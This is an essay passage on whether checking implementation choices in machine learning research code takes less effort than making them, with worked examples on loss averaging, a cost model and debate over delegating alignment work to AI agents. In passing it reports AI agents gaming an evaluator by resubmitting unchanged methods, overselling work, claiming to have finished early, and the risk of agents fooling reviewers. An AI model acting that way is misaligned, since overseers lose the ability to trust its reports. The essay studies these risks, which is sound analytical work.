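# Whether checking an implementation choice is cheaper than making it

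## What an implementation choice is and what it takes to check one

An implementation choice is a decision the research plan leaves open about how to carry out an experiment. Machine learning plans leave many such decisions open. A plan may call for training a language model by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and comparing it with a baseline. Whoever writes the code then decides how to average the training loss, which baseline to run, at what length to cut off an answer and which failed runs to discard. Most of these decisions do not affect what the study finds. A consequential choice is one that would change the study's conclusion if someone made it differently.

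Senior researchers have long delegated these decisions to junior colleagues, and they now also delegate them to AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps largely on their own. Delegation saves labour only if checking the work takes less labour than doing it. The generation-verification gap is how much less effort it takes to check a piece of work than to produce it. For some work the gap is very large. For example, a computer may need weeks to find the prime factors of a large number, but a single multiplication confirms them. The gap can also be zero, or negative, as when a decision that took three minutes needs a two-hour experiment to check.

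### People set the direction, agents write the code

The question has become practical in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In many plans for automating the field, people set the research direction (the questions, targets and priorities that a study serves) and AI agents carry it out. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch such a programme in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, drawing on earlier proposals by Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Josh Clymer. In its early stage, people set targets and high-level directions and judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that the next model is safe. Agents optimise models against alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models.

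Leaving implementation to agents and the hard judgements to people protects human judgement only if people can check the details that agents settle. Following Leike, Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp tasks, which have clear criteria that experts agree on, to fuzzy tasks, which do not. Writing code for an experiment is one of their examples of a crisp task, but they add that tasks which "appear crisp" contain "many judgement calls about details". In automated red teaming, where an agent searches for situations in which another model misbehaves, the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret a record of the model's actions and how to present the results. Those decisions affect the fuzzy questions that people kept for themselves, such as whether the experiment was valid. The remark about judgement calls is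 a small part of a wider argument that automated research could yield confident but wrong safety assessments. If people cannot check the details, the person who picked the question may receive an answer that depends on a decision nobody looked at.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a working system of this kind. People choose an alignment failure, such as deception or flattery of the user, and the benchmarks that measure it. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, writes the code, trains a small model for about half an hour and receives a score from a separate evaluator. In some runs the agents started from an experienced researcher's written idea and were told to implement it faithfully, "filling in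 the details the proposal leaves unspecified". These runs scored about the same as runs in which the agents chose their own direction, so the human contribution was mostly the benchmarks and the rules.

Across all runs the agents proposed 1,601 methods, too many for a person to check by rerunning them. The system therefore requires a short paper on each method before training starts. An AI monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the paper omits a "load-bearing" detail, such as the training objective or how the data was constructed. The paper must let a reader reproduce the run, but a method can pass this check even if nobody knows which of the documented details the result depends on. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150, so a person's time is the expensive part of any check that needs one.

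Outside alignment, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) delegated more to an agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. A single agent spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network, using roughly one hundred experiments and 2,400 hours of processor time. The published record lists nine human interventions, from issuing the brief to closing the programme. The agent made every decision about which hypothesis to try, what code to change and how to interpret the result.

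### Bugs and choices

An implementation choice is a decision that competent people could make either way and give reasons for, even when it determines the result. This distinguishes it from a bug, which is wrong under any reading of the plan. For example, a script has a bug if it tests a model on the questions it trained on and reports the score as performance on new questions.

A checker can find many bugs by comparing the code with its specification, a written statement of what the code or experiment is supposed to do. This doesn't work for an implementation choice, which exists only because the plan did not cover the point. The checker instead has to ask whether the study's conclusion would have been different had the author chosen otherwise. A paper-code discrepancy, a meaningful difference between the method a paper describes and the method its code carries out, falls between a bug and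 an implementation choice. It may come from a slip or from a deliberate decision in the code that was left out of the paper.

Choices of this kind are common and mostly mundane. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the ones that arise when researchers run experiments on agents: which version of a model to use, how many tokens or turns to allow in each condition, whether memory carries over between trials, which runs to exclude as outliers, and how to aggregate across runs. Any of these choices can have an innocent justification, but each also lets an experimenter keep whichever option produced the hoped-for result. Agents exploit the same freedom. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that noise in the scoring might raise its score.

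### A worked example: averaging a loss

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the program computes a loss for each token, a number that training is meant to lower. It has to combine these losses into one figure for the whole batch of answers, and somebody has to decide how to average them. Suppose a batch holds two answers, one with 10 tokens at a loss of 2.0 each and one with 90 tokens at a loss of 1.0 each.

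| | Average within each answer, then across answers | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 | (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 |
| Loss for the batch | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Weight of one token in the short answer | 1/20 | 1/100 |
| Weight of one token in the long answer | 1/180 | 1/100 |
| Share of the total weight in the long answer | 50% | 90% |

Under the first rule a token in the short answer weighs nine times as much as a token in the long one. Under the second all tokens weigh the same, and the long answer dominates. In code the two rules look like this, where the mask marks the positions that hold real tokens:

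```
loss = ((token_loss * mask).sum(dim=1) / mask.sum(dim=1)).mean()   # per answer
loss = (token_loss * mask).sum() / mask.sum()                      # per token
```

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) shows both versions and calls this "a difference most people don't know they're choosing".

The line's effect on a trained model depends on the algorithm around it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for teaching models to reason, has the model write several answers to the same question and scores each one. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer shares that advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The original formula averages over the tokens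 in each answer, so if two wrong answers of 10 and 90 tokens have the same negative advantage, each token in the longer one receives a ninth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one does. When two right answers have the same positive advantage, tokens in the shorter one get the larger boost.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, worked out this bias and then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with and without it. Under standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as gains in reward slowed. The corrected version, which divides by a constant instead of each answer's length, limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test benchmarks. It also dropped the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the averaging rule.

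DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on, and researchers often took this as a sign that it was developing skills such as self-reflection. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from the averaging rule, so the choice of rule matters to anyone who cites answer length as evidence of reasoning.

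Liu and colleagues also read the code of five well-known open-source implementations of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm. The PPO formula contains no division by answer length, but all five implementations divided by it. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where every text fills a window of fixed length, so the division is by a constant and does no harm. Whether the line counts as an error depends on the specification. It is a discrepancy if the specification is the PPO formula, but an implementation choice if the plan asks only for reinforcement learning. Several competent teams had made that choice without commenting on it.

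Other measurements show smaller effects. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on a larger training system, switched from per-answer to per-token averaging because the old rule penalised gibberish and repetition too weakly in very long answers. The switch raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 41% to 42%, as part of a series of changes that raised it from 30% to 50%. The team kept it mainly because training became steadier and answer length grew more healthily. A study that reported only final accuracy could have used either rule and reached much the same conclusion. Whether an implementation choice matters therefore depends on the claim it supports as well as on the choice itself.

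A checker also cannot assume that per-token averaging is always correct. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that it has its own bias: when wrong answers are longer than right ones, the penalties outweigh the rewards in the update. They trained two models under both rules and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. On one set of training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with per-token averaging (32.9% against 31.7%), while Qwen3-1.7B did better with per-answer averaging (46.1% against 43.5%). This difference did not fully hold on a second training set, where the larger model also did slightly better with per-answer averaging. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a similar dependence within one model family. Per-token averaging worked better for the base version of Qwen3-8B, while per-answer averaging did better on most datasets for the version already tuned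 to follow instructions.

### Four steps of checking

Checking a choice like this one takes four steps: noticing it, understanding it, judging whether it is likely to matter, and testing whether it did. A checker can complete one step and still fail at the next.

If anyone notices the choice, it is usually in code review, when someone other than the author reads a code change before the project accepts it. The averaging rule is one unremarkable line in the pull request, the set of code changes that reviewers typically receive. If the author relied on a library's default, the line is in the library instead. Long agent runs also leave more to read. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imagines a researcher who returns in the morning to 46 finished experiments. Overnight the agent has narrowed six model families to two and adopted a scoring threshold that throws out partly correct answers.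 The paper also reports interviews with 12 researchers and engineers who use agents, all of whom described difficulty in recovering what an agent had decided and why. One participant, whose runs lasted 5 to 30 minutes, needed 30 minutes to an hour to make sense of the output. Two others, with runs of up to 19 hours or more, needed at least two hours. These are estimates from a few people, and they cover every kind of sense-making, but they show that reading after the fact takes substantial time.

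A person who has noticed a choice still has to understand it well enough to name the alternatives and say what each would do. In his book, for example, Verma rightly singles out the averaging line and explains why it deserves attention. But he mistakenly attributes to per-token averaging the bias that Liu and colleagues derive from per-answer averaging, and he recommends switching to the rule they advise against.

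The third step, judging whether the choice matters, requires guessing the result of an experiment nobody has run. The checker needs to know what the study claims and often something about the particular model. Huang and colleagues trace the flip between their two models to how widely answer lengths vary and how much longer the wrong answers are than the right ones, neither of which is visible in the code.

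The standard way to test an implementation choice, rather than guess its effect, is an ablation, an experiment that changes that choice and holds the rest fixed. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone. The length bias in GRPO pushes those two conditions in opposite directions, so it could have produced the difference between them by itself. The study reran the comparison with the corrected algorithm from Liu and colleagues and found the same trends. The choice had not affected the study's conclusion, but establishing that required the extra runs.

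### What a check costs

A simple account adds up the work of the four steps. Suppose an agent has made N implementation choices, of which a share q are consequential. The checker reads all of them and flags some for a closer look. The detection rate d is the share of consequential choices that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate a is the share of harmless ones it flags. Each flagged choice then needs judging and testing, where judging includes the work of understanding the choice.

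| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of choices | 200 |
| q | share that are consequential | 0.02 |
| r | cost of reading one choice | 0.5 minutes |
| d | detection rate | 0.5 |
| a | false-alarm rate | 0.05 |
| j | cost of judging one flagged choice | 15 minutes |
| t | cost of testing one flagged choice | 120 minutes |

The number of flagged choices is F = N × (q × d + (1 − q) × a), and the whole check takes N × r + F × (j + t). The values are illustrative; no study measured them.

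With these values, 4 of the 200 choices are consequential, and the checker flags 2 of them. It also flags an average of 9.8 of the 196 harmless ones, so F is 11.8. Reading takes 100 minutes, judging 177 and testing 1,416, for a total of about 28 hours. A person who made each choice in 3 minutes would have needed 10 hours for all 200. The generation-verification gap is therefore roughly minus 18 hours, and the checker still misses half of the consequential choices.

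Recall is the share of real problems that the checker flags, which is d, here 50%. Precision is the share of flagged choices that are real problems, here 2 out of 11.8, or 17%. Harmless choices outnumber consequential ones 49 to 1, so precision is low even though the checker wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless ones. If that false-alarm rate fell to 1%, the time required would drop to about 10.6 hours, and the checker would still catch the same share of real problems.

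Testing time has the largest effect. If a test takes 5 minutes of the checker's time, perhaps because a machine runs it and the person only starts it and reads the result, the total falls to about 5.6 hours and the gap turns positive. The break-even point is about 27 minutes per test. The resources an ablation needs in practice vary widely with the size of the training run. Reducing reading time helps much less, since having a machine do all the reading would save 1.7 of the original 28 hours.

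Good judgement can make up for slow tests. The calculation assumes that the checker tests everything flagged. A checker who could dismiss all the false alarms after 15 minutes' thought, and test only the two real problems, would finish in about 8.6 hours even if each test took two hours. That is slightly less time than making the choices would have taken, but it assumes the checker makes no errors of judgement.

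The two consequential choices that nobody flagged are missed whether checking takes 28 hours or 5.6, because people can only test choices they have noticed. Flagging them would add 4.5 hours of judging and testing at the original rates, plus the time for the closer reading needed to find them. This account also treats choices one at a time, but two settings that are harmless separately can change a result together, and 200 choices form 19,900 pairs.

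## The dispute over whether research code is easier to check than to write

Plans to hand research over to AI agents usually assume that checking the work takes less effort than doing it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, defended this assumption in his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He called it a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and claimed that it holds for academic research, including alignment research. If he is right, researchers can leave most of the work to agents and spend their time evaluating it. Practice has since moved a long way in that direction. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reports that the coding agent Claude Code writes almost all of his team's research code, which people mostly wrote by hand at the start of 2025.

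### The argument from P and NP

Some of the intuition comes from complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of very large numbers add up to a given total. A list of 40 numbers has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible selections, and each extra number doubles the count, but checking any one selection takes at most 39 additions.

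Every problem in P is also in NP. Leike (2022) points out in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they do, there are many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

The step from there to research is weak. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ means believing that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. It gives no reason to expect that any particular piece of research will be easy to check. Many practical questions are not formal problems. Nobody can write down a formula that is true exactly when a certain refrigerator is the best one for its buyer, so that question belongs to neither class, and more computing power would not help answer it. Whether a study averaged its training loss in a reasonable way is more like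 the refrigerator question than the problem with the 40 numbers.

NP also guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. A selection that adds up to the total proves that one exists, but no comparably short proof is known for the claim that none exists. Code review has a similar asymmetry. In his talk, Leike imagines a language model that points to a line of code and an input on which the line fails. A person can confirm that bug far more easily than find it. But to rely on a result, a person needs to know that they haven't overlooked any consequential choice in the code, which is like having to rule out every selection.

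### Evidence from reviewing and shopping

Leike's 2022 essay draws on complexity theory and on everyday examples: sports spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play, comparing two smartphones is much easier than building one, and employers can judge work in a fraction of the time employees spend doing it.

Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, for four reviews of three hours each. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That agreement is less impressive than the difference in effort, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was right, since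 both committees may accept a paper whose result depends on a line of code that neither saw. Leike calls academic research "notoriously difficult" to evaluate and limits his conclusion to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

The same essay's example of food supplements fits implementation choices better than smartphones do. Supplements often lack the benefits or active ingredients that their labels promise, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out. When buyers cannot evaluate a product and regulators do not do it for them, poor products fill the market. The reader of a research paper is in a similar position, because they can see the accuracy figure but would need another training run to learn how the averaging rule affected it.

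Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution independently. This shows that the field can make progress only if some evaluation is possible, but not that people evaluate well. People may be too easy to convince, since an informal argument can look sound but contain a hidden flaw.

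He also names exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is a genuine signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Two of his exceptions concern code. A malicious author who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it. And if a reviewer may not run the code for fear of what it would do, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. Most experiment code is not malicious, and reviewers can run it, but an ordinary run shows only what the code produced with the choices it contains, not what it would have produced with others.

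### Programs that halt

Computability theory has an example in which checking is harder than making. Anyone can write a program that halts, or eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no general method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the result is "halts" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist.

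The obvious reply is that this argument compares two unequal jobs, because the maker has to write only one program, of any kind, while the checker has to be ready for every possible program. Someone who delegates work only has to judge the program that comes back, and can refuse it if it is obscure. Suppose the program searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stops when it finds one. A reader would have to settle the conjecture to know whether the program halts, so a sensible client would send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. For delegation, what matters is therefore whether a particular piece of work was easier to produce than it is to check.

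When a problem is well defined and has a single right answer, checking a solution never takes much more work than solving the problem, because the checker can solve it again and compare the answers. This limit doesn't apply to implementation choices. Suppose the author took three minutes to settle on averaging within each answer, and a checker takes another three minutes and settles on averaging over all tokens. They now know that two competent people disagree, but not whether the study's conclusion depends on the choice, which the author didn't have to know to write the line. Checking a choice can take more work than making it because the author only has to pick an acceptable option, while the checker has to know what the other options would have done.

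Sending work back also protects the client only from work that looks puzzling, while the serious mistakes come from work that looks fine. Nobody returns a pull request because one line averages a loss in a common way. A client who commissions many ideas and uses only the clearest can discard the rest unread, but someone deciding whether to trust one finished experiment needs an answer about every part of it that could have changed the result.

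Selecting work by human approval can make this worse. A commenter on the online copy of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's 2022 proposal to build AI systems that speed up alignment research, objected that searching for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. The commenter was invoking Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people or machines optimise for it. Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents trained on human approval. Even without any intent to deceive, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they overlook, so a reviewer who catches most errors in a colleague's code may catch a smaller share in an agent's.

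### What the checker has to be ready for

Someone writing code can stick to the parts of programming they know well, but a reviewer has to understand whatever the author used. A researcher writing a training script will probably pick a library whose defaults they already know. If an agent picks the library, the reviewer has to learn its defaults before judging whether they matter.

The reviewer also has to anticipate unfamiliar mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file `scheming_test.py`. A model that can see the name while being tested can infer the test's purpose. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a human reviewer would be unlikely to look for it. When a plan asks only for a test, the file name is an implementation choice, and it may determine whether the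 test measures anything.

How easily a client can check commissioned software depends partly on how well they know what they want. Suppose a contractor delivers a large amount of code for part of an app, and the client wants to know whether it does what they wanted and whether it has security holes. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, can in principle answer both questions. But the client first has to state exactly what they want in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the code. Some clients don't know what they want until they see a version that gets it wrong. Whoever writes a research plan is usually in the same position. The plan doesn't mention averaging because the writer never thought about it, though they could have settled it in half a sentence if they had.

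### Tasks where checking takes longer

Tasks differ so much in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do that a way of sorting them is more useful than the general principle. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts them by how long a solution takes to verify compared with how long it takes to produce. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds to make but years to test on a general population.

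Wei places some data-processing programs in the middle group, because following another person's code and verifying that it works takes as long as writing it. Much experiment code is of this type. It loads data, filters it, passes it through a model and aggregates the results, and a mistake at any stage still produces a number that looks like a valid result. He puts the code for a website like Instagram at the easy-to-check extreme, because a team of engineers takes years to write it but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. The website's code is much larger than a data script, but it is easier to check because users can see when the site is broken.

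Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem, and with good test cases, a computer can mark a programming exercise without anybody reading the code. But the preparation itself takes time, so it saves time overall only if there are enough checks. If an answer key takes 10 hours to write and cuts each check from 30 minutes to one, it saves time overall from the 21st check onward. A programming contest with thousands of entrants easily passes that number, but a one-off experiment may not. A more basic obstacle is that somebody can write a test for a decision only after realising that the decision exists, and a plan leaves many of its choices open because nobody noticed them.

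Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable and argues that the more of them a task has, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A competition coding problem has most of these properties, but the choice of an averaging rule is weak on several.

| Property | Competition coding problem | Choice of averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes, the test cases define it | No, the better rule varies with the model and the data |
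| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it needs at least one more training run |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with enough processors |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes, if the test cases cover enough | Poorly when the effect is about a point of accuracy |
| Solutions can be ranked by degree | Often not, since a solution passes or fails | Yes, by accuracy |

If Wei is right about training, AI systems will improve fastest at the kind of programming in the middle column. Their scores on coding contests would then be a poor predictor of how well they make the decisions in the right-hand column.

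### Whether experiment code is a crisp task

Much of the disagreement about research code comes from treating competition programming and experiment code as the same kind of task. Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, and his example of a crisp coding task was the programming competition, where an automatic checker tests whether a solution is correct. Bowkis and colleagues extended the label "crisp" to writing code for an experiment. Experiment code looks similar and uses the same languages, but it lacks the automatic checker that made competition code crisp.

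According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on measuring AI capabilities, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. The essay argues that long software projects contain many such tasks and that benchmarks leave them out because they are hard to grade. Experiment code can be fuzzy in both ways. If the plan is to "compare with a strong baseline", the goal is unclear because "strong" is undefined. "Train until performance stops improving" is a clear goal, but two people can look at the same noisy curve and disagree about whether it has been reached.

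A longer specification would help only up to a point, because programmers discover many requirements while they work. They find that one category in the data is far rarer than the others, or that a calculation becomes unstable when numbers get very small, and have to make a decision nobody foresaw. A junior researcher is expected to raise these questions, which show a supervisor where the plan was incomplete. If an agent settles them silently, the supervisor gets the same code but doesn't learn about those gaps. Proof-checking languages such as Lean have removed much of this difficulty in mathematics, because the specification is a formal statement and a computer checks every step of the proof. But most AI research is experimental, and no one has a formal statement of "a fair comparison between two training methods".

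Both descriptions of experiment code, crisp and fuzzy, are partly right because they apply to different lines. Where the plan specifies something, such as the model, the dataset or the number of training steps, a checker can compare the code with the plan and experts will agree on the verdict, so those lines are crisp or close to it. The plan gives no criterion for judging the implementation choices, so those lines are fuzzy. A single label for the whole script hides this difference. Calling it all fuzzy, for example, would suggest that a checker can't confirm that the right dataset was loaded.

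Fuzziness alone also doesn't make a choice hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues separate fuzzy tasks that people judge easily from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Hardly anyone can define what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise buses at a glance. Some implementation choices are just as easy to judge. For example, an experienced researcher knows without any written rule that 12 questions are too few to test a method. The averaging rule is harder to judge at a glance.

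### A scoring rule that favours one method

An error in scoring shows how a crisp number can rest on an unexamined choice. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one and ask how much of the strong model's ability survives. They measure this by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (score of the trained strong model − score of the weak model) / (score of the strong model trained on correct answers − score of the weak model)

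A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. PGR is easy to compute and rank, so it is a natural target for agents to optimise.

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%. An agent compares two training methods on 100 questions. Method A produces 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Method B produces 66 right answers, 24 wrong ones and 10 that the scoring program cannot read, perhaps because the model left out the marker before its final answer. The plan does not mention unreadable answers. Cases like this hypothetical one are common.

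| Treatment of unreadable answers | Score of A | PGR of A | Score of B | PGR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 70% | 0.50 | 66% | 0.30 |
| Left out of the total | 70% | 0.50 | 73.3% | 0.67 |
| Counted as right | 70% | 0.50 | 76% | 0.80 |

Counting unreadable answers as right is a bug, but a researcher could defend either of the other two options. One is to count them as wrong, because a user would get nothing from them. The other is to leave them out, because a formatting error is weak evidence about the model's knowledge. The choice takes up one line of the scoring program, and it determines whether method A or method B wins.

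The program's automatic tests would pass in all three cases, because they usually check that data passes through the program in the right shape. The problem would not show in the PGR figure either. An agent that tries many methods and keeps the highest scorer will tend to keep methods that produce unreadable answers, and it will discard better ones that produce readable answers. Everyone who runs the same program gets the same number, which can make the metric look more trustworthy than it is.

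### Whether mistakes come to light by themselves

Many software developers would answer that a team doesn't need to find every mistake in advance, because it can run the program, see what goes wrong and repair it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described the adoption of AI coding in similar terms, as a series of steps. In the later steps, people stop reviewing code themselves and improve the specifications and background information that the agent receives. When something goes wrong, they ask what information the agent lacked and how to supply it next time, rather than whether anyone read the code. Cherny placed Anthropic at the third step and himself at the fourth. His conditions are that automated review and sandboxing (running code where it can do no damage) accompany every step, that the agent can verify its own work from start to finish, and that a team establishes trust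 in these checks before it moves to the next step.

This is a reasonable way to build a product, because a faulty product usually produces complaints. In an experiment, a poor choice may not produce anything that a team would recognise as a fault. If the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) is far too high, the loss shoots up and the run collapses, so the agent lowers the rate and tries again without anyone having to read the line of code. But if a scoring rule overrates method B, it produces a better number than expected. Nothing in the loop flags that as a failure, so later iterations build on it.

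Researchers also probably look harder for errors when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them. If a method they hoped would work fails, they search the code for a reason, but if it works, they start writing the paper. Suppose 100 implementation choices distort results, 50 upwards and 50 downwards, and researchers find 80% of the distortions behind disappointing results but only 20% of those behind pleasing ones. Then 10 downward and 40 upward distortions remain, so four out of five remaining errors make the method look better than it is. These percentages are invented too, and the argument rests on a plausible account of researchers' motives, not on measurements of how often they check. It also implies that when everyone expects an unfashionable method to fail, no one checks whether a bad choice caused the failure.

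In safety research, the result people want is often that no problem was found. If an agent searches for misbehaviour in another model but builds too narrow an environment, it will find little, and its report will resemble a report on a safe model. A team that wants to release the model has no reason to be suspicious of that report.

Even a disappointing result does not show which choice caused it. In an experiment with 200 implementation choices, researchers may never learn whether a particular choice was to blame, because finding out would be a large project in itself. It is also possible that all the choices were sound and the idea was wrong.

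Automated checks can reduce the problem, but they depend on what the agent reports and on what the checks cover. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. These are one user's observations, and they don't include how often the behavior occurs. They mainly concern larger and harder tasks that a program can't easily check. A person who has stopped reading the code would also depend most on the agent's own account in those tasks.

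Bowkis and colleagues accept that iteration corrects most errors in most fields. Their example is the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon it. They add that iteration works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment has a particular difficulty, because an overconfident safety assessment may lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that tasks may be fuzzy partly because they lack safe feedback from outcomes. For example, a developer can test whether a model writes good code by letting it write some, but can't safely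 test whether it would misuse control of a power grid by giving it that control.

The averaging rule gives some support to each side. Iteration across the field did uncover the bias, but only through Liu and colleagues' close reading of formulas and code. A product team that relied on visible failures would have had little evidence of the bias, since models trained with the old rule performed well.

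### How empirical work compares with other research

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful about experimental research than the scoring example would suggest. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) compares three kinds of work by how people evaluate them. In what he calls "number go up" work, success means improving a metric. In normal science, which covers most of biology and physics, people ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted and how to interpret it, but they can test their answers with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science, which he notes humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating. He also expects commercial incentives to help, since companies that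 want to automate biology or AI development will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

Leike, by contrast, wrote in 2026 that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and that evaluating it requires research taste. The two positions are compatible because Carlsmith's claim is comparative. Work can be easier to evaluate than philosophy and still take more effort to check than to produce. Carlsmith's evidence also concerns whole fields over many years. Physics has a good record because many groups repeated, varied and argued over one another's experiments, and all of that work counts as part of the effort of checking. A single reviewer who has an afternoon to check one pull request has no such history to draw on.

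In a reply to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, quoted from the online version, Carlsmith grants that researchers still have to interpret test results and notice when one measurement captures what they care about better than another. He is optimistic because they have "rich empirical feedback loops" to help them. An implementation choice has such a loop if somebody runs the experiment both ways. In the scoring example, that would take very little work, because the answers already exist and only the scoring has to be repeated. For the averaging rule, it means training the model again. Carlsmith also observes that some alignment experiments could need a lot of computing power, for instance if researchers had to compare different ways of training a model from scratch.

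He also notes that people evaluate delegated work partly by examining the output and partly by what they know about the process that produced it. A supervisor who reads a junior colleague's code usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get the right answer and would have mentioned anything odd, so the supervisor can skip most of the lines. This evidence is harder to get for an AI agent, so the supervisor has to rely more on examining the output. Checking the same script could therefore take two people quite different amounts of effort, depending on who or what wrote it.

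### Four choices compared

The general arguments are easier to weigh when applied to a particular decision. The two questions that matter most are whether a written criterion for the decision exists, in the plan or elsewhere, and whether a poor decision would produce a visible sign.

| Choice left open by the plan | Written criterion | Visible sign of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Usually none | Training collapses if the rate is far too high |
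| Scoring on a public benchmark | Often the benchmark's official scoring program | Little in the score itself, but a comparison with the official program shows it |
| Averaging rule | Only if the researchers commit to a particular formula | Answers grow longer, which readers may take for reasoning |
| Effort spent tuning the baseline | Usually none | None, because a weak baseline makes the new method look better |

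Cherny's approach suits a badly wrong learning rate because a team can easily see the failure and quickly fix it without having read the code. It is less suited to a slightly wrong rate, which makes a method look somewhat worse than it is and may lead the team to drop it.

Leike's principle holds for the benchmark, and the label "crisp" is deserved. The plan left the scoring open, but someone else has already written a program that does it. A checker who knows that program exists can run it and the new scoring code on the same answers and compare the totals, while one who doesn't has to judge the new code line by line.

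The averaging rule supports the view that it can be unclear whether code matches a plan. Without an agreed formula, a reviewer has nothing to compare the code against, and the visible symptom does not show which line caused it.

The baseline is the hardest of the four to check. Suppose an agent spends 40 runs adjusting the new method and one run on the method it is supposed to beat. The code for both may be free of bugs and match the plan in every detail. The team gets the result it hoped for, so it has no motive to look further, and later researchers will expose the weakness only if they tune the old method properly. A reviewer could discover the imbalance in a minute by counting the runs, but the record of runs is usually not part of the pull request.

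## What human code reviewers find and what they miss

Researchers have studied code review in two ways. Some classify the comments and corrections from everyday reviews. Others plant known errors in code and count how many of them reviewers find. Both kinds of study deal with errors, not implementation choices, but they show how much a competent reader notices in someone else's code.

### Formal inspection

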